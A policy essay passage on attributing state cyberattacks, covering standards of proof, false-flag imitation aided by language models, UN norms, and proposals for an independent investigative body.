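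The six officers whom American prosecutors charged in 2020 belonged to a Russian military unit, so Russia would be responsible for what they did if the charges are true. Contractors are a harder case, because even if a company has China's Ministry of State Security as a client, an accuser would still need evidence that the ministry ordered or controlled the particular intrusion. The label "state-sponsored", which the five countries used for Volt Typhoon, doesn't establish this, because funding alone does not make a state responsible.

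A language model can help an attacker imitate a hacking group, but it cannot easily supply genuine orders, payments or personnel records that connect the group to a government. It could write a fake order, but the attacker would need to plant it where investigators would find and trust it. However, an attacker who imitates a well-known group may not need to forge the connection. Investigators already have strong evidence that Lazarus works for North Korea, so anyone who successfully frames Lazarus also frames North Korea.

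### Is there a duty to show the evidence?

United Nations experts added the risk of mistaken attribution to their list of threats in 2013, according to UNIDIR's *Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security Existing and potential threats* (2026). In 2015 they agreed on 11 voluntary norms for states. Under one of them, a state should consider all relevant information after an incident, including the wider context, the difficulty of attribution, and the nature and extent of the consequences.

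A later group of experts explained this norm in a 2021 report published by the United Nations. They advised victims to consider an attack's technical features, scale and context, and encouraged them to consult the suspected state. They added that an attack's origin in a country's territory or networks may not be enough to attribute it to that country's government, and that accusations against states "should be substantiated".

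Those words do not specify how much evidence an accuser needs or who should see it. The norms are not binding, and the sentence about substantiation is only advisory, although it appears in the report's chapter on international law. The United States, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands have said that international law does not oblige them to publish the evidence behind an attribution. The Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017), an influential study of how international law applies to cyber operations, also found no such duty, though it said that disclosure could be prudent. The CyberPeace Institute, a non-governmental organisation, criticised the 2021 report for never mentioning accountability in the context of state behaviour.

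China uses this gap in its replies. After the US Justice Department seized the Chinese contractors' domains in August 2026, foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said the American statement "lacks evidence" and, in the same reply, accused the NSA of attacking China's National Time Service Center, according to *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026). The Americans had at least needed a court's authorisation for the seizures, although normally nobody argues the other side at such hearings.

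Accusers do face a legal risk if they retaliate. A victim state may respond to an unlawful act with countermeasures, which are measures that would otherwise be unlawful. According to the Commission's commentary on its articles, a state takes countermeasures at its own risk, so a victim that misidentifies its attacker may itself break the law. Naming a culprit or expelling diplomats carries no comparable risk, because a state may do either without having been wronged.

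### Statements, sanctions and charges

The standard of proof depends on what the accuser wants to do:

| Response | What the accuser needs | Who can test the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement | No fixed standard, although some governments state how confident they are | Nobody, unless the government publishes it |
| Sanctions on people or organisations | In Britain, reasonable grounds to suspect involvement; in the European Union, a sufficiently solid factual basis | A court, if the target brings a case |
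| Criminal charges in the United States | Probable cause to charge, and proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict | A grand jury hears the prosecution; a trial court hears both sides |

These procedures also decide different things. Under the European Union's 2019 rules on cyber sanctions, sanctioning a person does not amount to blaming a state. A criminal trial decides whether individuals are guilty, and a conviction need not establish that their government is legally responsible. A state can seek a ruling against another state at the International Court of Justice, which has demanded fully conclusive evidence for the gravest charges. But the court can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Neither the United States nor China accepts it in general, so the court is unlikely ever to rule on Volt Typhoon.

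Imitation affects each standard of proof differently. If an investigator thinks there is an even chance that a suspect is guilty, finding an indicator with a likelihood ratio of 60 raises her estimate to 98%. If copying has reduced the ratio to 3, her estimate rises only to 75%. A minister who needs reasonable grounds for suspicion could probably impose sanctions at either level, but at 75% one in four people sanctioned on such evidence would be innocent. A jury that followed its instructions should acquit at 75%.

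Public accusations are the most vulnerable to imitation because a government can make them without meeting any fixed standard, and the accused has no court in which to challenge them. Governments that must respond within days, or that lack strong intelligence services, are the most likely to rely on clues that an imitator can copy.

Criminal charges are less vulnerable to claims of forgery because prosecutors have to name individuals. The 2020 indictment described email accounts and the work of particular officers, which nobody could have learned from the malware. But if prosecutors relied mainly on clues that others could copy and the accused appeared in court, the high standard of proof would help guilty defendants as well as innocent ones. This may matter more for criminals than for foreign intelligence officers, who seldom stand trial.

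### Blaming the innocent and excusing the guilty

An innocent state cannot clear itself by denying the attack. If every innocent state and 95% of guilty ones denied accusations, a denial would be only about 1.05 times as likely from an innocent state as from a guilty one, so it would be almost no evidence of innocence. The accused needs to see enough of the evidence to find what is wrong with it, as Kaspersky's researchers did when they showed that the Olympic wiper's header did not match its code. If the accuser publishes only a conclusion, an innocent state may have nothing specific to refute. It could invite investigators to examine its servers, but it would hesitate to open its networks to a rival.

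As the public learns about deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings made with AI, liars can more easily dismiss genuine recordings. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this the "liar's dividend." An accused state can similarly argue that a language model wrote the code or the ransom note. That argument is somewhat persuasive when the evidence is prose, but much less so when it is an email provider's account records or logs of past connections from a group's servers.

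The accused should therefore have to identify which evidence an imitator could have made and what in it doesn't fit. The accuser should have to show at least one piece of evidence that an imitator could not easily have produced. CVERC did not meet the first requirement, because it showed that the United States owned a tool but not that anyone had used it in these attacks. The five governments published no evidence in May 2023 that met the second. They may have had such evidence in secret, but a reader who distrusts all of them could not tell.

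For now, guilty states probably escape blame by claiming forgery more often than innocent states are framed. Framing an innocent state requires an imitation that withstands investigation, and experiments on copying named groups have not shown that models can produce one reliably. A guilty state only has to raise the possibility of forgery. But a single false accusation may do far more harm than a single failure to hold a guilty state responsible, especially if the accuser retaliates.

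Publishing more evidence would help with both problems, but it can expose an agency's sources and give imitators more to copy. Governments can reduce the risk of imitation by publishing evidence that is hard to fake even when its details are known, such as a hosting company's records. They could also show the full evidence to other governments in confidence, although a public that distrusts the accusers may distrust their allies too.

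### Proposals for an independent body

Microsoft has argued for an independent organisation that would investigate attacks by states and publish its evidence. Its president, Brad Smith, proposed one in 2017 and compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. In the same year *Stateless Attribution*, a RAND Corporation study commissioned by Microsoft, proposed a global consortium of technical experts in which governments would have no formal representation. The researchers hoped its independence would make its findings more credible than a government's.

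The main objection is that such a body would have too little access to evidence. It could not intercept communications or recruit informants, and victims often do not want outsiders to see their networks. It would therefore have to rely more on malware and other technical traces, the evidence that imitators can copy best. If governments supplied secret evidence, the body would lose some of its independence, and outsiders could not check its reasoning. Security companies might also hesitate to share findings they sell.

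An accused state could still reject the findings. In 2018 members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons gave it the power to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, despite Russian opposition. Its investigators blamed the Syrian air force in 2020, and Syria and Russia rejected the conclusion. The finding still gave other governments a firmer basis for judgment than a rival state's accusation. A body that investigates cyberattacks might likewise persuade states that had not taken sides, even if it never persuaded the accused.

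An independent panel that examined only the facts might meet less resistance than a body with a broader task. UNIDIR's *Non-Escalatory Attribution of International Cyber Incidents* (2023) separates attribution into factual, legal and political parts. The panel could check, for instance, whether a planted header fits its program or whether an AI company's account records support its published claims, while governments would still decide about law and policy. It could examine Anthropic's evidence for blaming China in 2025 without publishing customers' details, but it would need the company's consent or a law requiring the company to cooperate.

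Agreeing on shared standards might be easier than creating a new institution. The 2021 experts encouraged states to share their approaches to attribution, including how they distinguish its different types, and suggested that future work at the United Nations could develop common understandings. Common confidence levels would be a useful start, since "highly likely" may mean different things to different governments. They would not stop a government from overstating its confidence, and rivals would probably disagree about how much evidence to disclose.

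Official texts have barely begun to address how AI affects attribution. In July 2025, a working group open to all United Nations members adopted its final report, *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2025). Delegates noted that language models had "reduced barriers to entry" for malicious activity, including through AI-generated malware and deepfakes, but they did not mention attribution in that passage. The report also outlines a permanent Global Mechanism for further talks, according to IISD, a research institute. Governments could raise the subject there.

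In its report on the attacks of December 2025, CERT Polska judged the LazyWiper script to be probably machine-written and useless for attribution. A government accused of those attacks could quote that judgement in its defence, but it would still have to answer the evidence from the hijacked servers and routers.
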